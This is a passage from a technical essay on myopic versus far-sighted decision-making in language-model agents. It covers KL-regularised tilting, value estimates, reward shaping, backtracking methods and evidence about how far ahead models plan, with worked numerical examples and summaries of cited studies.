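Multiplying over T steps gives

P_step(path) ≥ π_ref(path) · exp(−TΔ/β)

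A tilted agent can still take any path that the reference policy could take. In the two-action trap, suppose the reference policy picks each action with equal probability, the scores differ by 1, and β = 1. The tilted agent then picks b with probability 0.27 and earns 0.27M on average, compared with 0.5M for the reference policy and nothing for the greedy agent. Its shortfall from the best policy still grows with M, because its average share of the prize stays the same.

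Over many steps, that share can become tiny. If the agent faces ten such forks and must get every one right, the unsteered model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts and the tilted agent about once in 500,000. β has to grow in proportion to T to keep the exponential factor from shrinking as tasks get longer. With Δ = 1 and 50 steps, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻²² at β = 1 and 0.37 at β = 50.

The floor is often far too low, since a path loses probability only at steps where it gives up immediate reward. A tighter version replaces TΔ with the total immediate reward the path gives up. If a task contains a single shortcut that offers Δ more immediate reward than the right path, the right path keeps at least exp(−Δ/β) of its original probability, however long the task is. In bug fixing with one reward at the end, no earlier action gives up immediate reward, so those steps don't lower the floor.

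The outcome also depends on the reference policy, since a capable one can tolerate a weak tilt toward wrong actions but not a strong one. Suppose the reference policy picks the right action 99% of the time at each of 50 steps, and so completes the whole task 61% of the time. Now suppose the score favours the wrong action by 1 at every step. A tilt with β = 1 lowers the completion rate to 26%, which still leaves a useful agent. With β = 0.25, which makes the tilt four times as strong, the rate falls to about three in ten billion.

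### How far the theorem reaches

The proofs construct the environment after the score is fixed. If the large reward came after a instead of b, the same greedy agent would be optimal. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but it doesn't establish how often useful tasks contain traps.

Late payoffs do produce traps in more natural settings. *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (2026) models a firm that earns a reward when it reaches a milestone. A myopic entrepreneur always picks the most cost-effective activity, but the best policy may switch between activities as the firm's position changes. For some parameter values, the myopic entrepreneur's loss comes arbitrarily close to the entire milestone reward. Agents face similar incentives when a developer scores them on visible progress but the most important work, such as finding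 the cause of a crash, shows no progress for a while.

Wang and colleagues' step from greedy scoring to chain-of-thought reasoning is open to a different objection. A chain of thought can compare several possible futures before the agent acts, so whether it amounts to greedy scoring is an empirical question. The evidence is mixed. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found explicit multi-move plans, often based on a misread board, in a model trained only to choose single moves, whereas *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) concluded that the planning in LLM reasoning traces is myopic.

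### When immediate reward is enough

The next-step rule implies that tilting on immediate reward is optimal when all available actions leave the agent with the same prospects, as in a list of unrelated questions. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes with Asymmetric Cost* (2017), which studies how to track a randomly changing quantity, lists three cases in which the myopic policy is optimal. They are when later costs don't count, when the quantity is drawn afresh each time, and when its future is already certain. In the last two cases, nothing the tracker could learn now would help it later.

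Tilting on immediate reward can also work when prospects differ, as long as the action with the highest immediate reward leaves prospects at least as good as any other action does. It then shifts the agent toward the best action, though more weakly than whole-episode tilting at the same β, and as β approaches zero the greedy agent becomes optimal. *Voluntary Renewable Programs* (2026) proves a result of this kind for building renewable energy capacity. Each expansion affects later ones, but expanding more now never leaves the programme with less capacity later. A programme that expands as much as it can in each period is therefore never behind any other feasible policy, and it reaches its target at least as early.

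Small changes to a problem can break such conditions. *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (2008) considers a radio user who tries to pick a free channel at each moment, and proves that the myopic choice is optimal under certain rules for how channels change. But there is a counterexample with four channels when a channel is more likely to be free after being busy than after being free. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) found that some published conditions for using a myopic policy as a bound on the optimal one held in no non-trivial example, and supplied replacements.

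For language models, Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, propose a condition for choosing one token at a time. They assume that partial texts have a utility u, and that the greedy method always adds the token that gives the highest utility so far. Their condition, "diminishing distance with more commons", is that adding the same token τ to two texts y and z of equal length never widens the gap between them:

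|u(yτ) − u(zτ)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)|

They also assume that the first token to depart from the best text changes the utility by at most a small amount ε. From these assumptions, they argue that greedy choice produces a text whose utility is within ε of the best text's. If the greedy text copied the best text's next token after a wrong one, the gap in utility could not widen, and the token that greedy choice actually picks is at least as good as the copied one.

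This reasoning works as long as the greedy text is level or behind. If it gets ahead partway through, the condition limits only the size of the gap, so the lead could become an equally large deficit at the next token. The two assumptions guarantee only a weaker result, that every text of L tokens, even one chosen at random, ends within Lε of the best. The assumptions themselves rule out traps, so this guarantee has little to do with greedy choice.

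Shin and colleagues tested their condition on pairs of answers from several datasets, including TruthfulQA, using distances between a model's internal representations of the texts. On average, the distances shrank as the texts shared more final tokens. But the theorem requires this to hold for every pair, and exceptions are easy to find in code. Adding the same last line to two drafts that look equally good can complete one program and crash the other. A relaxed version of the condition allows for such cases by having the method choose k tokens at a time, but the number of combinations the method must examine grows exponentially with k.

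The best evidence that immediate reward can be enough for an agent comes from programming, where each step is a whole turn. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, trained models that write a program, see one failed test and try again. They first collected attempts from a reference model and cut them off at different turns. The model in training then wrote only the next program, and its reward was the share of hidden tests that program passed, with no credit for later turns.

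On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, this raised one 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 22.7% to 31.7% and another's from 32.3% to 38.5%. In the multi-turn setting, the method outperformed two reinforcement learning methods that train on complete multi-turn episodes. Training used at most three turns, but the models kept improving over more turns in tests with up to eight.

Chen and colleagues justify the approach with a property called one-step recoverability, which they take from *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025). A task has this property if no single action reduces the best achievable return by more than 1, the largest reward for one turn. A task can meet this definition and still contain a trap, as Wang and colleagues' two-action environment does when M = 1, because the wrong move lowers that return by exactly 1. The results depend on a stronger property,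 which is that a bad attempt doesn't limit how good the next one can be, because each turn produces a complete new program. Even here the assumption is an idealisation, since a real model may be unable to write a correct program at all, and Chen and colleagues trained only on episodes in which the reference model had succeeded at least once. By contrast, when an agent edits the same files for 50 turns, its earlier mistakes stay in the code until it finds them.

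They also prove a result that does not depend on recoverability. If a policy stays within a KL divergence of η from the reference policy in every state, then its average reward on the reference policy's histories differs from its average reward on its own by at most an amount of order T√η. The reason is that a mild tilt can change only slightly which states the agent reaches. A standard inequality puts the difference at no more than

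(T − 1)/2 · √(η/2)

when each reward lies between 0 and 1. With three turns and η = 0.02 nats, this is 0.1. The policy that is best on immediate reward is then at most 0.2 per turn worse than the best policy of any kind that stays equally close to the reference. With 50 turns the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible average reward, so it guarantees nothing. For short episodes and mild tilts, ignoring the future costs little because the agent has little power to change it. Over long episodes that power can build up, and a score that includes later reward has more to offer.

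## How value estimates bring later reward into each step

An agent can account for later reward by scoring each action on a prediction of the reward still to come. If the predictions equal the exact value V, this reproduces whole-episode tilting, and it can use far less computation.

### What step-by-step choice saves

The most direct way to sample from the tilted distribution over whole episodes is rejection sampling. The reference policy runs a complete episode, and the developer either keeps it, with probability proportional to exp(return/β), or tries again. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the number of attempts grows with the largest factor by which the tilt raises the probability of any complete episode. With the exact value, the developer can apply the same procedure to each action. The total number of attempts then depends on the largest factor for a single action, multiplied by the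 number of steps, H. This per-step factor can be as low as 2 when the whole-episode factor is 2^H.

Suppose a task has H forks, the reference policy takes the right branch half the time at each one, and only a perfect run earns a reward. A strong tilt roughly doubles the probability of each right branch, which raises the probability of a perfect run from 1/2^H to nearly 1. With ten forks, getting a perfect run takes about 1,000 attempts when sampling complete episodes, but about 20 single-action draws when sampling action by action. With 50 forks, it takes about 10¹⁵ episodes or 100 single-action draws.

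This comparison leaves out the work of finding V, which Rohatgi and colleagues describe as typically intractable to compute. With 50 forks, the reference policy would almost never succeed, so its ordinary runs would contain almost no reward to learn from. Much of the work would move from choosing actions to training the value estimate, unless the estimate could learn from easier tasks or from episodes that start close to the goal.

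### Training a value estimate from rollouts

Developers usually train value estimates on rollouts, in which the reference policy finishes a partial episode and the reward is recorded. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied this to text, treating each token as a step. The method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a second model, the prefix scorer, to predict the reward of a finished response from an unfinished one. It first appeared in 2023 and became the standard point of comparison for later work.

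They trained the scorer in two ways. The first follows an earlier method called FUDGE. The reference model writes a complete response, a reward function scores it, and the prefix scorer learns to predict that score from every position in the text. A 200-token response therefore supplies 200 training examples. Because training minimises squared error, the ideal prediction is the average reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the response.

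The second way, CD-Q, uses the final reward only at the last token. At every earlier token, the scorer learns to match the average of its own predictions one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model wrote, but it needs the reference model's next-token probabilities during training.

To steer the model, Mudgal and colleagues divide the predicted reward for each candidate token by β and add it to the token's log-probability, which is ordinary tilting with predicted reward as the score. They also tried larger steps, in which the model writes K possible continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and continues from there. This achieved the same reward as choosing the best of a set of complete responses, with K as small as a tenth of the number of responses in that set.

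Later methods vary the source of the prediction and the strength of the tilt. Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, built the scorer into the language model, which then predicts the final reward as it writes each token. Their system uses these predictions to search a few tokens ahead. Its answers beat those from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, in 79.7% of comparisons on three general datasets. They estimate that searching 64 continuations, with four branches at each level, makes generation take only three times as long if the branches run in parallel. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) sets the strength of the tilt separately at each token, making the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that raises predicted safety to a chosen level. *Length Value Model* (2026) applies the same technique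 to a different goal, predicting how much text is still to come and tilting toward shorter answers.

### Expected reward is not the exact value

The prefix scorer predicts the average reward if the reference policy finishes the episode. The exact value V instead averages exp(reward/β), which gives more weight to the best outcomes. In the earlier example, A pays 1 at once, and B leads to a second choice between 4 and 0. The expected reward is 1 for A and 2 for B. With β = 1, the three possible scores give these results:

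| Score for each action | Probability of B | Expected return | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0.27 | 1.79 | 0.27 |
| Expected reward under the reference policy | 0.73 | 3.14 | 0.55 |
| Exact value | 0.91 | 3.67 | 0.94 |

Expected reward undervalues B because it is calculated as if the agent will return to the reference policy after this step. The reference policy would average 2 after B, but the tilted agent will also choose well at the second step and average 3.93. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the usual one for complete responses.

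In this example, the difference is mostly a milder tilt. Tilting on the exact value with β = 1.5 also gives a KL divergence of 0.55 nats, and the return is 3.19, barely more than the 3.14 from expected reward.

Tilting on expected reward also cannot leave the agent worse off than the reference policy. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026) considers the probability that a response will be acceptable if the original model finishes it. The paper proves that the total improvement from steering is the sum of the average improvements in this probability at each token, measured on the texts that the steered model writes. The same reasoning applies to returns. In the A/B example, the first choice adds 0.23 and the second adds 1.41, which raises the return from 1.50 to 3.14. Because tilting on expected reward cannot lower the return at any step,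 it cannot lower the total. Tilting on immediate reward lacks this guarantee, and it left the agent worse off than the reference policy once β fell below about 0.62.

Block and colleagues cannot compute this probability for real problems, so they replace it with a signal that takes less compute. After a failed attempt, they measure how much each candidate token's log-probability changes when the prompt includes feedback on that attempt. Tilting on this signal improved a 4-billion-parameter model in all eight combinations of benchmark and prompting method that they tested.

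An agent can do better than the reference policy and still do much worse than the best policy. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which going left always pays 0.1, while going right leads to a choice that pays 1 or 0. The reference policy picks the winning option only 5% of the time, so its expected reward for going right is 0.05. Suppose the reference policy goes left or right with equal probability and β = 0.1. An agent tilted on expected reward then goes left 62% of the time and earns 0.44 on average, while an agent tilted on the exact value goes right 99.8% of the time and earns almost 1. As β approaches zero, the first agent's average return falls towards 0.1.

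Always taking the action with the highest expected reward can be worse than sampling actions in proportion to their expected reward. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a task with H binary choices in which a first choice of 1 guarantees a tiny reward, while a first choice of 0 has half the expected reward but can lead to a reward of 1. With H = 20, the greedy agent earns about 0.002. An agent that picks each action in proportion to its reference probability times its expected reward earns at least 1/3, because it chooses 0 first a third of the time and weighting its later choices by expected reward then leads it to the full reward.

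When the reward is either 1 or 0, both scores depend only on the reference policy's chance of success, p. Expected reward multiplies an action's probability by exp(p/β), and the exact value multiplies it by

1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, the second factor is almost proportional to p. Under the exact value, an action with a 10% chance of success gets about 10 times the weight of one with a 1% chance, compared with 2.5 times under expected reward. For chances of 90% and 50%, the ratio is 1.8 under the exact value and 55 under expected reward. Using expected reward therefore changes the weights most when success is already likely and has little effect when it is rare.

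Zhou and colleagues tested both scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on MATH500. They used a value model with 1 billion parameters to steer language models with 8 billion, and used Controlled Decoding as the expected-reward baseline.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy: unsteered | Accuracy: expected reward | Accuracy: exact value | KL: expected reward | KL: exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
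| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH500, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The exact value was more accurate in all four cases, although each difference is small enough to be noise on its own. The difference in KL divergence is much clearer, since expected reward moved the model two to three times as far from the reference.

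Another of their experiments bears more directly on the dispute about planning. In the star-graph task, several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model to pick a first node at random and follow that path to the end, so with five paths it is right one time in five. The first node determines whether the model reaches the goal, much as in Wang and colleagues' traps. Steering with either kind of value estimate brought accuracy close to 100%. Two methods that retrain the model's own weights, REINFORCE and RPO, did no better than random choice. A model that writes one node at a time can therefore make the right first move if its score contains information about where each move leads.

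A value model trained only on the reference policy's episodes may be inaccurate in situations that only the steered agent reaches. Zhou and colleagues let the steered agent begin each training episode and hand over to the reference policy at a random point. A second round of this raised accuracy on their validation problems by about one point, roughly the typical gap between the two scores.

### Luck in the environment

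When a model writes text, its own choices determine what comes next, because each token is added to the end of what it has written. An agent that uses tools also faces events it does not control, such as a web page that doesn't load or a test that fails at random. In such cases, tilting whole episodes gives too much weight to luck, as the coin-flip version of the A/B example showed.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives a minimal case in which the agent has only one action, and a fair coin then decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. Tilting the episodes with β = 1 raises the probability of success to 0.73, although no policy can do better than 0.5.

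Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the calculation treats the environment as partly under the agent's influence, and that this makes the agent reckless.

Tilting only the agent's own choices leads to a rule that is easiest to write on the same scale as reward. Let V_soft(s) stand for the value of a state on that scale, with V_soft = 0 once the episode has ended. Working backwards from the last step,

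Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

E is an ordinary average over what the environment might do after action a. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β). V_soft(s) is the highest achievable value, starting from s, of expected return minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. If the environment is deterministic, V_soft is β · log V, and the rule is the same as whole-episode tilting. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses this recursion to analyse web agents.

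Suppose B in the A/B example now leads to the choice between 4 and 0 only one time in five, and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. An agent that always takes the 4 would average 0.8 from B, so A, which earns 1, is better. With β = 1, an agent using the whole-episode formula still picks B with probability 0.70, compared with 0.42 under the corrected rule. As β approaches zero, the agent using the whole-episode formula always picks B and averages 0.8, while the agent using the corrected rule always picks A and earns 1.

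Randomness also makes the correct value harder to learn. In a deterministic setting, a developer can run the reference policy many times from a given point and average exp(return/β). Zhou and colleagues use this method because it turns the problem into supervised learning with a fixed target. In a random environment, the same average gives the reckless value. Zhang suggests training the value model on its own estimate for the next state instead, but Zhou and colleagues avoid this because it is known to be unstable with deep networks.

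Expected reward doesn't have this problem, since a plain average of returns is correct whether or not the environment is random. *VIMPO* (2026) uses it for a related reason, to avoid estimating how much KL divergence the policy will accumulate later. Expected reward may therefore be more practical for agents with unpredictable tools, even though it is less exact in theory.

### Adding the change in value to immediate reward

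Developers can also put the value estimate into the reward itself. Potential-based reward shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and rewards the agent for increasing it. *PGPO* (2026), which adapts the idea to agents that act over many turns, gives the standard form of the extra reward:

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 when the return is a plain sum. The extra rewards then cancel over an episode, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies this to training conversational agents. A turn earns credit when it raises the potential, and the last turn receives the final reward minus the credit already given, so the total for the conversation stays the same.

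Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind does not change which policies are optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds even if the potential is wrong, as long as it is zero at the end of every episode. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that the discount in the shaping term must match the one in the return.

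The theorem's guarantee holds for an agent that maximises its total reward, but not for one that looks only at the current step, because the potential is that agent's only source of information about the future. In the original A/B example, a potential of 0.5 after B would make B worth 0.5, compared with 1 for A, so the agent would still prefer A. With a potential of 2, it would prefer B.

The ideal potential for per-step tilting is V_soft. The shaped reward for an action, averaged over any randomness in the environment, is then Q(s, a) − V_soft(s). In the A/B example with β = 1, V_soft is 2.73 at the start and 3.33 after B. The shaped reward is 1 − 2.73 = −1.73 for A and 3.33 − 2.73 = 0.60 for B. Tilting on these shaped rewards gives B a probability of 0.91, the same as in the full calculation.

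This choice of potential also makes every normaliser Z_t equal to 1, so the two kinds of tilting become identical. The agent still follows a one-step rule, but the reward in that rule now fully accounts for later reward.

In practice, the potential is only an estimate. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes how an ideal potential would behave for computer-checked proofs. Its value would rise as the model adds correct steps and collapse at the first error, so the faulty step would receive the penalty and later steps would receive nothing. But the paper assumes no access to the true value and uses this ideal as a guide to good feedback. An overseer's forecast could also serve as the potential.

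### How small errors in the value grow

Value estimates for real tasks contain errors, which can compound when an agent chooses one step at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a reference policy that writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely. The goal is to avoid c, so the exact tilted distribution picks a or b with equal probability at each step. Suppose the value estimate is perfect except that it is too high by a small fraction ε whenever the latest letter is a. The agent then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at each step.

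With ε = 0.1, that probability is 0.524, close to one half. Over 100 steps, the agent writes about 52 a's on average instead of 50, a small error compared with the standard deviation of about 5. Over 10,000 steps, it writes about 5,238 instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation is only about 50. The number of extra a's grows in proportion to H, but the standard deviation grows only with √H, so their ratio grows like ε√H. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is about 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.98 after 10,000.

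The agent loses no reward from this error, since it never writes c. The error only changes which successful strings the agent produces. That matters when a developer wants varied or representative outputs, but it is weak evidence that errors stop agents from reaching distant goals.

In a second example, the agent does lose reward. The reference policy writes H random bits, and the return is the fraction that are 1. With β = 1/H, the exact tilted agent writes a 1 with probability 0.73. Suppose the estimate arrives one step late, so the score for a partial string is the true value of the string without its latest bit. Both options for the next bit then get the same score, and the agent behaves exactly like the reference policy. Its return is 0.50, although the estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 2. A coding agent would face the same problem if its value model could score an edit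 only after the next test run.

Both failures come from estimates that are inconsistent from one step to the next. The value of a position should equal the average value of the positions one step later, weighted by the reference policy. In the letter example, the estimate after an a is too high by ε, but the average of the estimates one step later is too high by only ε/2. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if an estimate satisfies this equality at every position, its errors don't grow with episode length. Such an estimate is the exact value for some slightly different reward, so the agent samples correctly for that reward.

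Ordinary training doesn't enforce this condition, because it fits the prediction at each position separately. Some estimates satisfy it automatically, such as the probability a fine-tuned model gives a partial text divided by the probability the reference model gives it. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this may be why such implicit estimates guided models better than explicitly trained ones in earlier experiments, though the implicit ones may be harder to learn.

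### Repairing errors by backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, lets the agent undo steps. At each point, the agent can add an action or erase the latest one. The weight for adding an action is its reference probability times the estimated value of the result, as before. The weight for erasing is the estimated value of the current position. If the estimates are exact, adding and erasing have equal total weight, so the agent moves back and forth at random until it stops at a complete text. If a position has a higher estimated value than every position that could come next, the agent is more likely to erase than to add.

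Erasing bits fixes the problem in the example with the late estimate. The estimate cannot help choose the next bit, but one step later it shows whether that bit was good. When the last bit is a 0, VGB's next move erases it 65% of the time, compared with 41% for a 1, so bad bits are less likely to remain.

If the estimates are always within a fixed factor of the true values and the exact reward is available at the end, VGB's complete texts can provably match the target distribution as closely as a developer likes. However, backtracking makes it slower. The number of moves grows with H³ in the basic method and H² in a refined version, compared with H for an agent that never backtracks. VGB also requires actions that can be undone. Text can always be erased, and code edits can often be reversed, but an agent cannot take back an email it has sent.

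The experiments used small models and short outputs. On the letter task with trained value estimates, VGB stayed closer to the target distribution than ordinary step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew as the strings got longer. In a task designed to make the value hard to learn at many positions, VGB found successful answers in less time, even though it made extra moves.

In their first experiment with language models, Rohatgi and colleagues used the task of balancing brackets. They gave a small model a type of opening that was rare in its training data, and trained the value estimate on 10,000 of the model's completions. They compared VGB with two methods that choose among blocks of text. They tried many combinations of block length and number of candidates for these methods, and none beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

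The results were more modest for code, where a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, but made no clear difference to the types of object in the tests or the number of distinct tests.

In the last experiment, the model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The value estimate was not trained and recorded only whether the text had broken the rule so far and how many tokens remained. Step-by-step sampling with this estimate can reach a point where every natural next word contains an "e". VGB can backtrack from there, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated its sentences more coherent.

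## Planning already present in the model's activations and reasoning text

A value estimate adds information about the future to the score, but the reference policy may already contain such information. Tilting multiplies the model's original probabilities, so if the model tends to propose actions that make sense in the long run, tilting on immediate reward still selects among those proposals.

The return from tilting on immediate reward depends greatly on the reference policy. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between A, which gives a reward of 1 at once, and B, which leads to a choice between 4 and 0. When the reference policy picked every option half the time, tilting with β = 1 gave an expected return of 1.79. If the reference policy is instead the far-sighted agent from that example, it picks B with probability 0.91 and has an expected return of 3.67 before tilting. The same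 tilt lowers the probability of B to 0.79 and the expected return to 3.37, which is still far better than 1.79. With β = 0.25, the probability of B falls to 0.16 and the expected return to 1.47.

An agent tilted toward immediate reward can therefore still plan ahead if its reference policy does, but a strong tilt can destroy that planning when immediate reward favors actions that are worse in the long run. How much planning the agent can inherit depends on how far ahead real models plan.

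### Why next-token training can produce lookahead

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of existing text, so its predictions don't affect what comes next. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a model trained this way can still take later text into account, because doing so improves its predictions. Training also directly rewards preparation for later tokens. A transformer (the standard design for language models) uses activations from earlier positions when it predicts a token, so training adjusts those activations to help with later tokens as well as the next one.

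Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give a mathematical version of the argument. An autoregressive model scores each possible next token and normalises at every token. An energy-based model gives each complete response one score and normalises once over all responses, as whole-episode tilting does. They prove that every model of either kind has an exact counterpart of the other kind. If the score of a response is a sum of token scores r, the matching next-token score q is

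q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_y exp(q(s, y))

where s is the text so far, y is the next token, and s′ is the text with y added. At the last token, q is just r. This is the recursion for V_soft from the previous section, with β = 1 and log π_ref counted as part of the reward. A next-token model with the right scores therefore has the value of the future built into them.

The computation needed to get q from r grows exponentially with the length of the response, because V covers every possible continuation. Training avoids this calculation. Blondel and colleagues show that, if both kinds of model are flexible enough to fit the data perfectly, ordinary next-token training has the same minimum loss as training a model on complete responses. They checked this on artificial languages tiny enough to compute every probability exactly, and the two kinds of model converged to the same loss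 along similar paths.

Their result bears on an objection by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), who argued that next-token training is structurally short-sighted. In the star-graph task, where a model must write the path from a central point to a goal, training shows the model the correct path so far at every position. After the first node, the model can predict each new node by following the only edge that leads onward. Only the first node requires looking ahead, and the model gets little help in learning how to choose it. Blondel and colleagues reply that a model that chooses the first node correctly still minimizes the training objective, so the difficulty lies in reaching that minimum. This distinction may matter little to a developer working with a real model. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) proposes changing the training so that transformers look ahead in their internal states.

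The guarantee is also weaker for models that don't reach the minimum. If every next-token score is within ε of its ideal value, the KL divergence between the model and its ideal counterpart is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum number of tokens. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 20 nats. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that next-token models have the harder task, since they must estimate the value of all possible futures from the text so far.

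The equivalence is also weak evidence of planning, because it holds for every next-token model, even one that looks only at the previous word. Such a model computes nothing about the future, yet its counterpart still scores each response by the log-probability the model gives it. The result removes a reason to think that next-token models cannot plan, but finding out whether they do requires experiments.

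Pretraining also teaches a model to anticipate how a text will continue, which may have little to do with success. A model that predicts programmers' work accurately will also predict their failed fixes. The ideal result of reinforcement learning on complete responses, by contrast, is the distribution tilted on the return, and Blondel and colleagues describe such training as compressing that distribution into a next-token model. Many reference policies for agents have already been trained this way, so their token probabilities partly reflect later reward before any developer adds a tilt.

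### Planned words and short horizons

The clearest evidence of planning in a model's activations comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, internal features representing "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". This shows that the planned word influenced the words leading up to it. But the plan covered a single line of verse, which is much shorter than one turn of a coding agent.

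In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for plans over longer passages of reasoning. Their method, Tele-Lens, trains a small network to predict what will come later, such as the final answer, from a model's activations at each token of its chain of thought. They applied it on 12 tasks to two models, Qwen3-32B (2025) and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) that they had trained on those tasks with reinforcement learning to make its reasoning shorter and more decisive.

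On tasks that require many dependent steps, the probe could read the final answer only near the end. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe was at around 50%, about as good as guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and above 90% afterward. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points in a network belonged to the same loop, and the probe could read the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop. On easier questions, early activations gave a rough indication of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching. They conclude that the models have a short planning horizon.

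That conclusion depends on what counts as a plan. For the counting task, going through the digits and reporting the total is a complete plan, and a model can have it without knowing the total in advance. Similarly, an agent can plan to reproduce a crash, find its cause and fix it without yet knowing the cause. The answer probe is good evidence that these models did not work out the answer ahead of their written steps, but weaker evidence that they lacked a procedure for finding it.

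Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that a model's planning horizon changes as it writes. They argue that a human-written prompt differs subtly from the text a model would produce itself, so the model is initially uncertain about which continuation to aim for. It settles on a plan as its own text accumulates. If so, a plan formed early would be a poor guide to later text, even in a model that can plan.

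The researchers tested this on two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In one experiment, each model guessed the heights of random British adults, making 60 guesses in a row in each of 69 runs with different starting heights. The researchers measured how well activations at one point predicted later guesses. The predictions worsened rapidly with distance, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens they improved as the run went on, until activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

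This increase may not reflect planning. Models that always choose the most likely token, as these did, often fall into repetitive patterns, which are easy to predict. Each regression at a given position also used more than 3,500 activation values to fit only 69 runs, so it could match those runs closely without accurately predicting new ones.

In the other experiment, the models saw 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the list. Their first numbers were often too low. When the true mean was 10, for example, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When Llama instead continued a list it had written itself, the average was 9.4. However, Llama's first number changed significantly in five of the seven conditions and moved closer to the true mean in only three of those five, while Qwen's did not change significantly in any. Yan and colleagues also note that ordinary prose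 may not follow the same pattern.

A model's plans may be least settled at the start of its response, when it often commits to an approach. Tilting on immediate reward could therefore have a large effect at that point, for better or worse.

### What the myopic gap measures

A 2024 experiment seems to show more directly that models are short-sighted. In *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. They defined the myopic gap as the probability of the model's most likely complete answer minus the probability of the answer it writes by always choosing the most likely next token. Searching every possible answer is infeasible, so they used beam search and their own lookahead method to find likely ones. They called an answer myopic if the gap exceeded 0.01.

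| Benchmark | Errors that were myopic | Correct answers that were myopic | Accuracy of myopic answers | Accuracy of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.5% | 57.3% | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| MATH | 61.8% | 52.7% | 26.6% | 34.4% |

Ma and colleagues report the figures in the first two columns, and the last two are calculated from their counts. Myopic answers were wrong more often, but most correct answers were myopic too, so the gap predicts error only weakly. It also does not establish that short-sightedness caused the mistakes, since harder problems might produce both larger gaps and more errors.

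The gap comes from the rule for choosing tokens, so it does not measure planning inside the model. In Karan and Du's example, the most likely complete response has probability 0.40, but choosing the most likely first token leads to a response with probability 0.25, a gap of 0.15. If these were the correct probabilities, a model that had considered every possible future perfectly would have the same gap. The difference between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution has the same source.

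The threshold also affects the results. The gap cannot exceed the probability of the most likely answer, so no answer can count as myopic if every possible answer has a probability below 0.01. Such low probabilities are common for long answers because each extra token lowers the probability. The measure may therefore miss myopia in the longest answers, where it could matter most.

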